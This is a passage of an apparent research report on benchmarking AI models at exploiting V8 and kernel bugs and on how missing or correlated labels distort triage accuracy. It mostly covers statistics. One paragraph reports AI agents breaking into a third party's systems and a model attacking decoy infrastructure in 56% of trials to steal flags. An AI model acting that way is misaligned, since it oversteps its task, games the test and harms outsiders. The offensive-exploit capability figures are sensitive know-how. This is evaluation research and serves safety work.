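| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained exploit primitives inside the V8 sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gained access to memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran arbitrary code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A program checks every capability, without an AI judge. For example, to get credit for reading memory, an exploit must return a random number that the checker has just placed there. The checker runs each test under three different memory layouts and gives credit only if all three runs succeed. This rule denied credit to 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses. It also rejects a genuine exploit that works one time in three, although the same exploit could succeed on ExploitGym, where an agent can reset the target and try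 again. The two benchmarks could therefore label the same bug differently.

The tiers make failures more informative. Of the 23 bugs that Mythos Preview didn't use to run code, three gave it access to memory outside the sandbox, and at least 14 more gave it primitives inside the sandbox. A yes-or-no label would group these 17 with bugs the model could barely trigger. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, connects the tiers to patching decisions. A bug that only crashes V8 should be fixed but isn't a high priority, one that gives access outside the sandbox is a high priority, and one that allows arbitrary code execution needs an immediate patch. An evaluator could use the same scale to penalize an AI system less for calling a bug exploitable if a solver came close to running arbitrary code.

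Lee and Brumley's second set of attempts with the same model overturned some of the failures. In this version, automatic prompts urged the agent to keep working or to wrap up in time, and Mythos Preview ran code on 16 bugs, two fewer than in the standard version. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined total at 21, so only 13 bugs appear in both sets. Three of the 23 original failures (13%) were therefore wrong as negative labels, and five of the 18 original successes would have been failures if Lee and Brumley had run only the second version.

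Some of the successes also contradict other kinds of labels. Mythos Preview exploited CVE-2024-0519, for which Bugcrowd knows of no public exploit, so a search of exploit collections would have missed it. With CVE-2023-6702, experts underestimated what an attacker could do with a bug they already knew to be exploitable. Public exploits existed but worked only some of the time. Lee had discussed a more reliable approach with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview made that approach work almost every time.

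### What newer models did to the old failures

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gives a bug full credit if any of five attempts runs arbitrary code. Taken at face value, the score means that all 23 bugs Mythos Preview failed to exploit in the spring were exploitable, and that labeling them "not exploitable" because of those failures was shown to be wrong within four months.

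OpenAI cautions that the score may be inflated because Astra could have learned about these older bugs in training. That makes the score a less reliable measure of Astra's skill, but it matters less for labels, because a working exploit shows that a bug is exploitable even if the model remembered how to write it. A bigger problem for labels is an exploit that uses the wrong bug, which happened at least once. Astra failed to exploit CVE-2023-6702, then recalled a different vulnerability from 2024 and used that to run code. Mythos Preview and earlier public exploits show that CVE-2023-6702 is exploitable, but Astra's run does not. Because of this confirmed substitution, the 100% score can't prove that all 23 bugs are exploitable.

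Lee and Brumley had argued that their automatic checks made it unnecessary for a judge to decide whether an exploit used the intended bug. OpenAI's example suggests otherwise, at least for code execution. Rerunning each exploit on a build that fixes only the assigned bug would catch many substitutions, because an exploit that still works there must depend on something else. If the exploit stops working, the result is less conclusive, because the fix may also have moved things in memory that the exploit relied on. OpenAI had a related problem with SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark for finding bugs in JavaScript engines. The benchmark's public grader compares vulnerable and patched builds, but OpenAI found that the grader couldn't identify the cause accurately enough and added an AI agent to audit each run.

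To reduce the role of memorization, OpenAI assembled a newer set of 20 high-severity V8 bugs, disclosed between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on this set. The drop from 100% is probably due in part to the model not knowing the bugs, and may also be due in part to the bugs being harder. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the model discovered two unknown vulnerabilities during this test and used them in an exploit chain. A positive label from such a run needs to specify that the assigned bug was exploitable in combination with flaws that nobody had yet reported. After the maintainers fix those flaws, the exploit may fail even on a build that still has the assigned bug.

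Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze. OpenAI used an updated version with 869 tasks, so Astra exploited about 368 bugs. Mythos Preview's two-hour run had exploited at most 157 of those. If the updated version only removed tasks, at least 211 of Mythos Preview's 741 failures (28%) now appear to have been on exploitable bugs, up from a known minimum of 11% in May. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Mythos Preview, because OpenAI limited the number of tokens (the units of text a model produces) and set no time limit. But an exploit shows that a bug is exploitable whether it came from a better model or a larger budget.

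OpenAI also tested whether models would cheat, using ExploitGym tasks that it described as the most difficult or impossible. In an earlier incident, agents working on ExploitGym had broken into a third party's systems. In the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, went after decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of trials when it ran without production safeguards. Astra never did, and it solved some of the tasks legitimately. An agent that steals a flag by attacking the infrastructure hasn't exploited the assigned program. The updated ExploitGym keeps agents offline throughout, which makes such shortcuts harder and protects outsiders.

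Browser tests at OpenAI followed the same pattern as the benchmarks. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and exploit primitives in Chromium and Firefox but did not produce a complete working exploit "under the conditions tested". Astra later produced one for a hardened browser that OpenAI hasn't named. It first succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that the build lacked some of the mitigations in the public version. Without their check, the label would have listed mitigations that the tested build didn't have. Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours.

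### When AI exploits grade AI judgments

Using AI-built exploits to score AI judgments causes little circularity for positive labels, because a flag is equally good proof whoever wrote the exploit. The main remaining circularity is in the judging, since GPT-5.5 judged exploits by GPT-5.5 and a Claude model judged exploits by Claude models. The human audit partly guards against favoritism, but its 58 runs are too few to rule out a modest bias.

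Negative labels can be circular in a more damaging way, because the label can be a copy of the judgment it is supposed to test. Suppose an evaluator labels crashes by having Opus 4.7 try to exploit them. The model stops after 14 minutes with the wrong conclusion that a crash is unexploitable, and the evaluator records "not exploitable". When the evaluator later has Opus 4.7 triage the same crash, the model gives the same wrong answer, which is marked correct.

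A solver from another developer avoids this exact loop but also misses some exploitable bugs. In ExploitGym's two-hour runs, GPT-5.5 exploited 29 bugs that Mythos Preview did not, and Mythos Preview exploited 66 that GPT-5.5 did not. If labels came from Mythos Preview alone, GPT-5.5 would lose points for calling those 29 bugs exploitable, even though it had working exploits for them.

A model may also recognize that a crash is exploitable without being able to write the exploit. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but was still far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Labeling crashes by whether Opus 5 can exploit them could therefore mark some of its correct judgments as false alarms.

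Evaluators can limit the circularity by combining exploits from several developers' models and by making each solver use its full budget, even if it reaches a conclusion sooner. They can also mix in kernelCTF and v8CTF bugs, which are known to be exploitable, without telling the solver which ones they are. A solver that fails to exploit many of these is probably missing exploitable bugs elsewhere too.

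Retrying old failures with newer models is also becoming affordable. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Jaeho Lee (2026) found that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated system that found, validated and wrote patches for 948 Linux bugs through which a local user could gain higher privileges. The whole run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per bug. At such prices, a benchmark's maintainers could retest several hundred old negatives whenever a much stronger solver appears.

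Each retest should add a dated entry and keep the old one, so that anyone can recompute earlier scores. If an AI system called one of Mythos Preview's 741 unexploited bugs exploitable in May 2026, that answer would have counted as a false positive. If Astra exploited the same bug in September, the May answer was correct, but someone could find and correct the score only if the dataset had both entries.

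## How missing exploits distort measured triage accuracy

An AI system loses a point for a correct judgment when an exploitable crash is wrongly labeled "not exploitable". If the label source misses most exploitable crashes, this happens hundreds of times in one test. Accuracy and precision can then fall far below their true values while recall stays the same, and a useless tool can score higher than a good one.

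### One tool, 1,000 crashes and 60 public exploits

The tool in the earlier table of 100 crashes had a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose it classifies 1,000 crashes from 1,000 different bugs, and 300 of them are exploitable. It flags 240 of the 300 exploitable crashes and 70 of the 700 that are not exploitable. Its true precision is 240/310, or 77%, and its true accuracy is 87%.

The evaluator doesn't know which crashes are exploitable and uses public exploits as labels. Exploits exist for a random 60 of the 300 exploitable crashes, a label coverage of 20%. The evaluator treats the other 940 crashes as unexploitable, a shortcut that *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) finds in some published evaluations. The tool still flags the same 310 crashes, including 48 of the 60 with a public exploit.

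| | Labeled exploitable | Labeled unexploitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool answers "exploitable" | 48 | 262 | 310 |
| Tool answers "not exploitable" | 12 | 678 | 690 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

| Measure | True value | Value against these labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 77% | 15.5% |
| Specificity | 90% | 72% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 73% |

Of the 262 apparent false alarms, 192 are exploitable crashes that the tool judged correctly. A maintainer who saw only the measured precision would think more than five in six warnings were wrong, when about three in four are right.

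Comparing tools by accuracy is even more misleading. The table also includes a perfect tool, a cautious one with 50% recall and 99% specificity, and one that labels every crash "not exploitable".

| Tool | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 76% |
| Original | 87% | 73% |
| Cautious | 84% | 84% |
| Always "not exploitable" | 70% | 94% |

The tool that never finds anything comes first. The perfect tool scores 18 points less because 240 of its correct warnings count as errors.

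### Why recall survives and precision doesn't

The same result holds for any numbers as long as omission is random, meaning that whether an exploitable crash has a public exploit is unrelated to whether the tool flags it. Let π be the prevalence, r the tool's recall, s its specificity and c the label coverage. The share of all crashes that the tool flags is

q = πr + (1 − π)(1 − s)

and its true precision is πr/q. Of all crashes, a share πc has an "exploitable" label, and the tool flags a fraction r of those. The share that is both flagged and labeled exploitable is therefore πcr, which gives

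measured precision = πcr/q = c × true precision

measured recall = πcr/πc = r

In the example, measured precision is 0.2 × 77.4% = 15.5%. Measured precision can't exceed label coverage, so even a perfect tool would have a measured precision of only 20%. This makes precision figures from datasets with different coverage hard to compare. A tool with a measured precision of 15% at 20% coverage has a true precision of 75%, while a tool with a measured precision of 30% at 60% coverage has a true precision of only 50%.

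Accuracy changes in a different way:

measured accuracy = true accuracy − π(1 − c)(2r − 1)

The term π(1 − c) is the share of crashes that are exploitable but have no public exploit. On these crashes, correct flags are scored as errors and misses as correct answers. A tool's measured accuracy therefore falls if it flags more than half of them and rises if it flags fewer. The original tool loses 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 14.4 percentage points. The cautious tool flags half, so its measured accuracy doesn't change.

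Machine-learning researchers call data like this positive-unlabeled, since each case is either a known positive or unknown, and they call c the labeling frequency. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) uses that term, and "selected completely at random" in its title refers to random omission. The same problem occurs in molecular biology, where an experiment can prove that a protein has some activity, but a failed experiment doesn't prove that the protein lacks it. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) shows that known positives are enough to estimate recall, while precision and the false-positive rate also require the prevalence. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) reviews 51 articles that propose classifiers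 for such data and points out that many popular measures can't be calculated exactly without full labels.

When exploits are missing at random, an evaluator can still use one test set to rank tools by recall or precision, because the missing labels leave every tool's recall unchanged and multiply every tool's precision by the same factor c. Rankings by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can change. The original tool has a true F1 of 79% and the cautious tool 66%, but their measured scores are 26% and 28%, which puts the cautious tool ahead.

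Some tools give each crash a score instead of a yes or no. Evaluators often summarize these scores with the AUC, the probability that the tool scores a random exploitable crash above a random harmless one. Jain and colleagues' formulas show that missing labels pull the AUC toward 50%, the value for random guessing. In the example, 240 of the 940 crashes counted as harmless (26%) are exploitable, so a tool with a true AUC of 90% would have a measured AUC of about 80%.

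The measured recall of 80% is unbiased but imprecise. It comes from 60 crashes, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 4.5 if all 300 had labels. This error could easily reverse the ranking of two tools whose true recall differs by five points.

Unbiased recall also requires correct "exploitable" labels. Suppose 20 of the 700 harmless crashes have fake public exploits, like the AI-written ones that VulnCheck rejects. The tool correctly clears 18 of these 20, but those 18 count as misses. The tool now appears to find 50 of 80 exploitable crashes, and its measured recall drops to 62.5%.

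Wrong positive labels can be common. For *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks and found that one of their data collectors had recorded every Exploit-DB entry as an attack. Correcting this reduced their list from 5,620 to 3,574 vulnerabilities. Attackers may have exploited some of the 2,046 removed vulnerabilities, but a published exploit isn't evidence that they did.

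### When the easy bugs get the exploits

If exploits are missing at random, every exploitable crash is equally likely to have the wrong label, which is class-dependent noise. But public exploits are more common for popular software and bugs that are easy to trigger, so the noise is feature-dependent and can bias recall too.

Suppose that 100 of the 300 exploitable crashes are easy to recognize and the other 200 are hard. The tool flags 95 of the easy ones and 145 of the hard ones, so its true recall is still 80%. If all 60 public exploits are for easy crashes, the tool flags 57 of them and its measured recall is 95%. An evaluator who has only the labels cannot tell that this figure is too high.

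The ranking by recall can now reverse as well. A second tool flags 80 of the easy crashes and 180 of the hard ones, for a true recall of 87%. Its recall against the 60 labels is 80%, which is 15 points lower than that of a tool that finds 20 fewer exploitable crashes.

Precision moves with recall:

measured precision = c × true precision × (recall on labeled crashes ÷ recall on all exploitable crashes)

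For the first tool, this gives a measured precision of 18.4%, slightly higher than under random omission but far below the true 77%. An evaluator would see excellent recall and very low precision from a tool whose true recall is 80%, and might conclude that it flags too many crashes as exploitable.

The bias can also go the other way, because researchers who want to show off their skill may prefer to publish exploits for difficult bugs. If all 60 labels came from the hard crashes, measured recall would be about 72.5%.

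### What the exploit records show about omission

Suciu and colleagues tested whether their 12 sources of exploit evidence favored particular kinds of bugs. They chose eight traits, which were the six most common vulnerability types in their data, whether the bug affected Windows, and whether it affected Linux. They ran a chi-squared test on every pair of source and trait to check whether the two occurred together more or less often than chance would explain. They required a significance level of 1%, adjusted for the number of tests.

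Every source depended on at least four of the eight traits. All 12 depended on whether a vulnerability was a buffer error (CWE-119, a category that covers many memory-safety bugs), and 11 depended on whether it affected Linux. Path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, had the weakest link and mattered in only three sources.

These tests don't fully prove that exploits are missing from the record more often for some bugs than for others. If buffer errors were exploitable more often than other bugs, a complete and accurate record would also show a dependence on bug type. Known gaps in coverage, such as the lack of Linux bugs in Symantec's attack data, are stronger evidence.

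Labels for whether a source file contains a vulnerability also miss many cases. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (Croft, Babar and Chen, 2022) examined 22 releases of Firefox and counted 443 vulnerabilities reported soon enough to appear in the labels for a release, and 1,341 that were already in the code but were discovered only in later releases. The earlier labels would have covered at most a quarter of the vulnerabilities now known, which is close to the 20% in the example. The late discoveries also seemed to cluster in certain parts of the code. Coverage may well be worse for exploitability, which is harder to determine than whether a file has a vulnerability.

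Suciu and colleagues also simulated an extreme case of uneven omission. They took the vulnerabilities with a public proof of concept and hid every functional exploit for those with one trait from the training labels. They trained their classifier on what was left and tested it on the original labels. The table gives the classifier's precision at the threshold where it finds 80% of exploited vulnerabilities.

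| Exploits hidden during training | Negative training labels made wrong | Precision at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 83% |
| Buffer errors (CWE-119) | 14% | 78% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 20% | 61% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 14% | 58% |

Hiding the exploits for any of the other five traits lowered the classifier's performance by only two or three points. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the classifier could often compensate for the bad labels by using other information about the same vulnerabilities.

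Mislabeling cross-site scripting bugs, which let an attacker put scripts into someone else's web page, harmed the classifier five times as much as mislabeling buffer errors, even though the same share of negative labels was wrong in both cases. This is probably because more of the cross-site scripting bugs were exploitable. In the training data, 93% of them had functional exploits, compared with 44% of the buffer errors, so a classifier that learned to dismiss the whole type was wrong far more often for cross-site scripting.

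This simulation concerns training labels, while the example of 1,000 crashes concerns test labels. Bad training labels made the classifier worse, and the loss was measurable because the test used the original labels. Bad test labels make the score wrong without changing the tool. In practice, a developer often takes both sets from the same source. If exploits for buffer errors were missing from both, the classifier would learn to classify buffer errors as unexploitable, and the test would count those answers as correct.

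### Why accuracy on new bugs looks worse

Label coverage usually grows with a bug's age, because people have had longer to write and publish an exploit. An evaluator who scores the same tool on old and new crashes will therefore get different results even if the tool is equally good on both. This table uses the tool from the example, still assumes that exploits are missing at random, and uses plausible coverage values.

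| Age of the bugs | Label coverage | Measured precision | Measured accuracy | Accuracy of always "not exploitable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 4% | 70% | 98.5% |
| 1 year | 15% | 12% | 72% | 95.5% |
| 5 years | 30% | 23% | 74% | 91% |

Evaluators can easily mistake this pattern for memorization. They often compare an AI model's results on bugs from before and after its training cutoff, and treat worse results on the newer bugs as a sign that the model memorized the older ones. Here, precision drops from 23% to 4% without any memorization. Recall is better for this comparison because randomly omitting exploit labels doesn't change it, but a month-old test set may have too few labeled exploits to measure recall well.

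Published estimates of how long exploits take to appear after disclosure vary widely. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (2020), Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues studied 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 (4%). The median exploit appeared two days after disclosure, but the mean delay was 91 days, so a minority must have taken much longer. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked only at vulnerabilities with evidence of attacks. Among the 1,337 whose first recorded proof of concept came after disclosure, the median delay was 610 days, and a quarter took more than four years.

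The two medians come from different populations and records. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy took their dates from Exploit-DB and posts on messaging channels, so they would miss earlier exploits published elsewhere, and the true delays may be shorter. Any such study also leaves out exploits that haven't appeared yet, which makes the delays look too short. If the 610-day median is roughly right, though, a dataset that allowed a year for exploits to appear would have missed more than half of those 1,337.

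Labels can therefore differ between copies of the same dataset made at different dates. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) describes this effect in tests of vulnerability detectors, where a file labeled clean at one date can be labeled vulnerable at the next. The paper calls some of these cases "seen but believed negatives". *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review, likewise warns that a label for future exploitation depends on how long someone watched for exploitation and on what the exploit list's maintainers accept.

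A fixed window makes old and new bugs more comparable, because recent bugs no longer look safer just for being recent. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) counts a vulnerability as exploited only if evidence of an attack appears within 30, 60 or 90 days of publication, and leaves out vulnerabilities whose window hasn't ended. The window doesn't raise coverage, however, and the comparison is fair only if exploits appear about as quickly as they used to. If AI has made exploit writers faster, a 90-day window will have higher coverage in 2026 than in 2020, and the same tool will seem more precise on the newer bugs.

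In Mosk's data, the same window also works differently for different vendors. The figures cover vulnerabilities published from January 2024 to March 2026, with evidence up to October 28, 2026. The first group is IBM and the launch partners in Project Glasswing, which gave those partners early access to Mythos Preview.

| Vendors | Flaws with public exploit code | Exploited flaws detected within 90 days | Median delay to first evidence of attack |
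|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing group | 4.6% | 76% | 0 days |
| 26 other large non-Chinese firms | 2.5% | 77% | 6 days |
| Chinese firms | 2.3% | 38% | 175 days |
| All others | 4.8% | 66% | 17 days |

The exploited flaws in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which botnets attack in large numbers. Mosk concludes that attacks on Chinese products are observed later, not less often. Labels based on a 90-day window would cover 76% of the exploited flaws in the Glasswing group's products but only 38% of those in Chinese products. A tool equally precise on both would therefore look twice as precise on the Glasswing group's products.

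The share of flaws with public exploit code also varies by a factor of two, but that alone doesn't show a difference in coverage. Some vendors' flaws may be harder to exploit, or their products may attract less research.

### Checking only the crashes a tool flags

Evaluators can have experts investigate the crashes instead of relying on public exploits. Because experts are expensive, they often investigate only the crashes the tool flagged, which is the most common form of partial verification.

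In the example, the experts would check 310 crashes and find 240 exploitable. That gives the correct precision of 77%, but recall remains unknown because nobody has checked the other 690 crashes. Recall would be 100% if none of them were exploitable, but only 29% if 600 were.

Checking a few unflagged crashes can produce misleading figures. Suppose the experts also investigate a random 69 of the 690 unflagged crashes and find 6 exploitable. Among all the crashes they checked, the tool flagged 240 of 246 exploitable ones, an apparent recall of 98%, and cleared only 63 of 133 harmless ones, an apparent specificity of 47%. The true figures are 80% and 90%. The error comes from combining all of the flagged crashes with a tenth of the unflagged ones as if both groups had been sampled at the same rate.

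Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer, where doctors usually recommend a biopsy only for men whose blood test is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men with lower results. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out the unchecked patients makes recall look too high and specificity too low, as in the crash example.

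Checked cases can also be an unrepresentative sample. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid lumps, identifies partial verification as the most frequent source of bias in the studies it covers. Laboratories had generally confirmed the diagnosis only for lumps that surgeons had removed, which were more likely to be cancerous. According to the review, AI tools trained and tested on those lumps probably look better than they are. Crashes selected for expert analysis are a similar sample, with a higher proportion of exploitable crashes than a fuzzer's raw output.

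Much of the current evidence on AI bug finding comes from partial verification. The 94% valid rate in Anthropic's disclosure program measures the precision of Claude's reported findings and doesn't show how many bugs Claude missed. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepBinary, a benchmark in which AI agents search 12 parts of the Windows kernel for bugs without being told where to look. An automated grader assesses each reported crash. Seven models submitted 334 reports, of which 248 (74%) described a valid bug that the same model hadn't already reported. Nobody knows how many bugs those parts of Windows contain, so the benchmark can't measure recall.

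Comparing the models puts an upper limit on the share of buggy functions each one found. Together, the seven models reported bugs in 154 different functions. Claude Opus 5 reported bugs in 52 of these and GLM 5.3 in 13, so they found at most 34% and 8% of the functions with bugs. Their precision, 86% and 50%, would have given little idea of how much either had missed. GLM had inspected at least 113 of the 154 functions, so most of its misses were in code it had looked at.

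### When the tool and the label make the same mistakes

Missing exploits usually make a good triage tool look worse than it is. But when the tool makes the same errors as the labels, its measured accuracy can be too high. This risk is greatest when another AI model assigns the labels.

Suppose that an AI grader labels all 1,000 crashes and has the same error rates as the tool. Each of them is wrong about 130 crashes: 60 exploitable ones that it dismisses and 70 harmless ones that it calls exploitable. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same wrong answer, so the tool gets credit wherever both are wrong. The number of answers scored as errors is

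errors by the tool + wrong labels − 2 × crashes where both are wrong

| Crashes where both are wrong | Answers scored as errors | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 19, as expected if their errors are independent | 222 | 78% |
| 65 | 130 | 87% |
| 100 | 60 | 94% |
| 130 | 0 | 100% |

The tool's true accuracy is 87% in every row. Its measured accuracy is higher than that whenever it repeats more than half of the grader's errors. When it repeats exactly half, the two happen to be equal, even though 130 of the labels are wrong.

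A triage tool can score higher than a more accurate one if it shares more of the grader's errors. Suppose the grader mislabels 130 of 1,000 crashes. One tool is wrong about 50 crashes, all of which the grader labels correctly. Its true accuracy is 95%, but it disagrees with the grader on 180 crashes and scores 82%. A second tool is wrong about 130 crashes, 100 of which the grader also gets wrong. Its true accuracy is 87%, but it disagrees with the grader on only 60 crashes and scores 94%.

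AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers as labels, weaker models generally scored too high, especially those from the same company, and stronger models scored too low. An evaluator who uses this year's best model to grade next year's triage system will therefore probably underestimate that system.

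A panel of models helps less than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI graders provided about as much independent information as two. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of their ten graders, and a stronger correlation among the most capable models. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. Neither study tested exploitability judgments, so the size of the effect on crash triage is unknown.

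Such errors are possible in DeepBinary, a crash-related benchmark, because GPT-6 Sol is both the grader and the model that found the most bugs. Several features limit the risk. The grader accepts a report only if the crash recurs on fresh virtual machines, a check that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. It rejected all 30 test reports in which the researchers had paired a real crash with a false explanation. People also corrected 10 of its 334 verdicts, mostly about how serious a bug was or whether two reports described the same one.

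Shared errors could probably do the most harm in estimates of severity. The grader receives the agent's explanation of the bug and the crash records, but not the code that caused the crash. It then estimates a bounty, which is $500 for a bug that only crashes Windows and $8,000 for memory corruption that could give a local user higher privileges. If Sol as the agent misclassified an ordinary crash as that kind of memory corruption, and Sol as the grader accepted the explanation, the estimate would be 16 times too high. The grader matched vendors' impact ratings 95% of the time on 30 publicly reported vulnerabilities, but that test doesn't show how well it catches Sol's own mistakes.

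## Estimating accuracy from imperfect labels

Evaluators can correct some of these distortions without determining whether every crash is exploitable. Each correction needs extra information, such as the label coverage, a second exploit source or expert checks on a random sample, and is only as reliable as that information.

### Dividing by label coverage

In the example of 1,000 crashes, the tool flagged 310, of which 48 had a public exploit, so its measured precision was 15.5%. If exploits are missing at random, an evaluator who knows that label coverage, c, is 20% can divide 15.5% by 0.2 to recover the true precision of 77%.

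Knowing the prevalence would work equally well. As *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains, label coverage is the share of cases with a positive label divided by the prevalence, which here is 6% / 30% = 20%. Evaluators seldom know either figure exactly, so they should report results for a range:

| Assumed coverage | Implied exploitable crashes | Corrected precision | Corrected accuracy |
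|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 375 | 97% | 92% |
| 20% | 300 | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 240 | 62% | 83% |
| 30% | 200 | 52% | 81% |

Someone who knows only that coverage is between 16% and 30% should report a precision between 52% and 97%. Coverage much below 16% is unlikely, because at 15% the corrected precision would be 103%.

Chance adds more uncertainty. The tool flagged 240 exploitable crashes, and each had a 20% chance of having a public exploit. The number with public exploits would usually fall between 36 and 60, so an evaluator who knew c exactly could still get a corrected precision from 58% to 97%.

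If some of the positive labels are wrong, the evaluator also needs to know how many. Jain and colleagues show that the correction then requires the share of false positives among the labels. In the earlier variation with 20 fake exploits, the tool flagged 50 of 80 labeled crashes. If the evaluator knows that 20 of the 80 labels are fake and that 300 of the 1,000 crashes are exploitable, two equations give the tool's recall r and false-positive rate f:

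60r + 20f = 50

300r + 700f = 310

The solution is r = 80% and f = 10%, the true values.

For tools that give each crash a score, *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* shows how to estimate how many of the tool's answers are right and wrong from where the known positives fall in its ranking. If 80% of the crashes with public exploits are in the top 310, about 80% of the other exploitable crashes should be there too. This again assumes that exploits are missing at random.

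### Estimating coverage from two exploit sources

Ecologists estimate the size of a wild population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many crashes are exploitable. Suppose one source has exploits for 60 of the 1,000 crashes, another has exploits for 45, and 9 crashes appear in both. The first source covers 9 of the second source's 45 crashes, or 20%. If it also covers 20% of all exploitable crashes, there are 60 / 0.2 = 300 of them. In general, the estimate is

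exploitable crashes = (number in first source × number in second source) / number in both

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a similar proposal for estimating how many vulnerabilities remain in a program. A code review team finds some but leaves them unfixed, and the evaluator counts how many of them the testers also find.

With only 9 crashes in common, the estimate is very uncertain. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard, less biased version of the formula, along with its variance. Here that version gives an estimate of about 280 exploitable crashes, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 146 to 414. The first source's coverage could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 41%, and the tool's precision from 38% to 100%.

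That interval is valid only if the sources are independent, meaning that a crash in one source is as likely as any other exploitable crash to be in the other. Exploit sources rarely meet this condition, because people write exploits for the same famous bugs and copy them from one collection to another. If the two sources shared 18 crashes instead of 9, the estimate would drop to 60 × 45 / 18 = 150. Coverage would seem to be 40%, and the corrected precision would be 39%, about half the true value. Sources that specialize in different platforms make the estimate too high, because they have few crashes in common even when each covers its own platform well.

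We can't tell from the two lists alone how dependent they are, because that depends on the crashes missing from both. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show how much an estimate can change with the dependence assumed. They used four lists that together documented 4,400 civilian deaths in the Kosovo war, and estimated a total of 9,691 deaths under one assumption about how the lists were related and 16,941 under another. They recommend giving no estimate if no assumption can be justified from what is known about the data.

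They also recommend checking how the result changes as the assumption changes. For the two sources that share 18 crashes, an evaluator can vary how much being in one source raises a crash's odds of being in the other:

| Odds multiplied by | Exploitable crashes | First source's coverage | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 150 | 40% | 39% |
| 2 | 213 | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 276 | 22% | 71% |
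| 4 | 339 | 18% | 87% |

The true total of 300 corresponds to a multiplier of about 3.4. The evaluator can't derive that multiplier from the lists, so they have to justify it from knowledge of how each source collects exploits.

With more sources, a model can divide the exploitable crashes into hidden groups, such as famous and obscure bugs, and assume the sources are independent only within each group. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show that such a model needs at least twice as many sources as groups, so two groups require at least four sources. Even then, it can't reliably count bugs for which nobody would ever publish an exploit.

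AI solvers aren't independent sources either. In the main ExploitGym runs, Mythos Preview exploited 157 bugs and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and Wang and colleagues report an overlap of 91. The capture-recapture estimate of the total number of exploitable bugs would be about 207, with an interval of roughly 193 to 220. But models had already exploited 239 across the full set of runs, and GPT-6 Astra later exploited about 368 in an updated version of the benchmark. The interval accounts for chance but not for both models tending to succeed on the same easier bugs.

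### Replacing one source with a random sample

Evaluators can make the two sources independent by creating one themselves. They draw crashes at random, without looking at which have public exploits, and investigate every crash in the sample. Doerfler and colleagues, who call this sample an anchor stream, applied the idea to breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area, where hospital reports recorded only some recurrences. Reviewers examined the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients, and the team combined their findings with the hospital reports. Like those reports, exploit collections record positives but not negatives.

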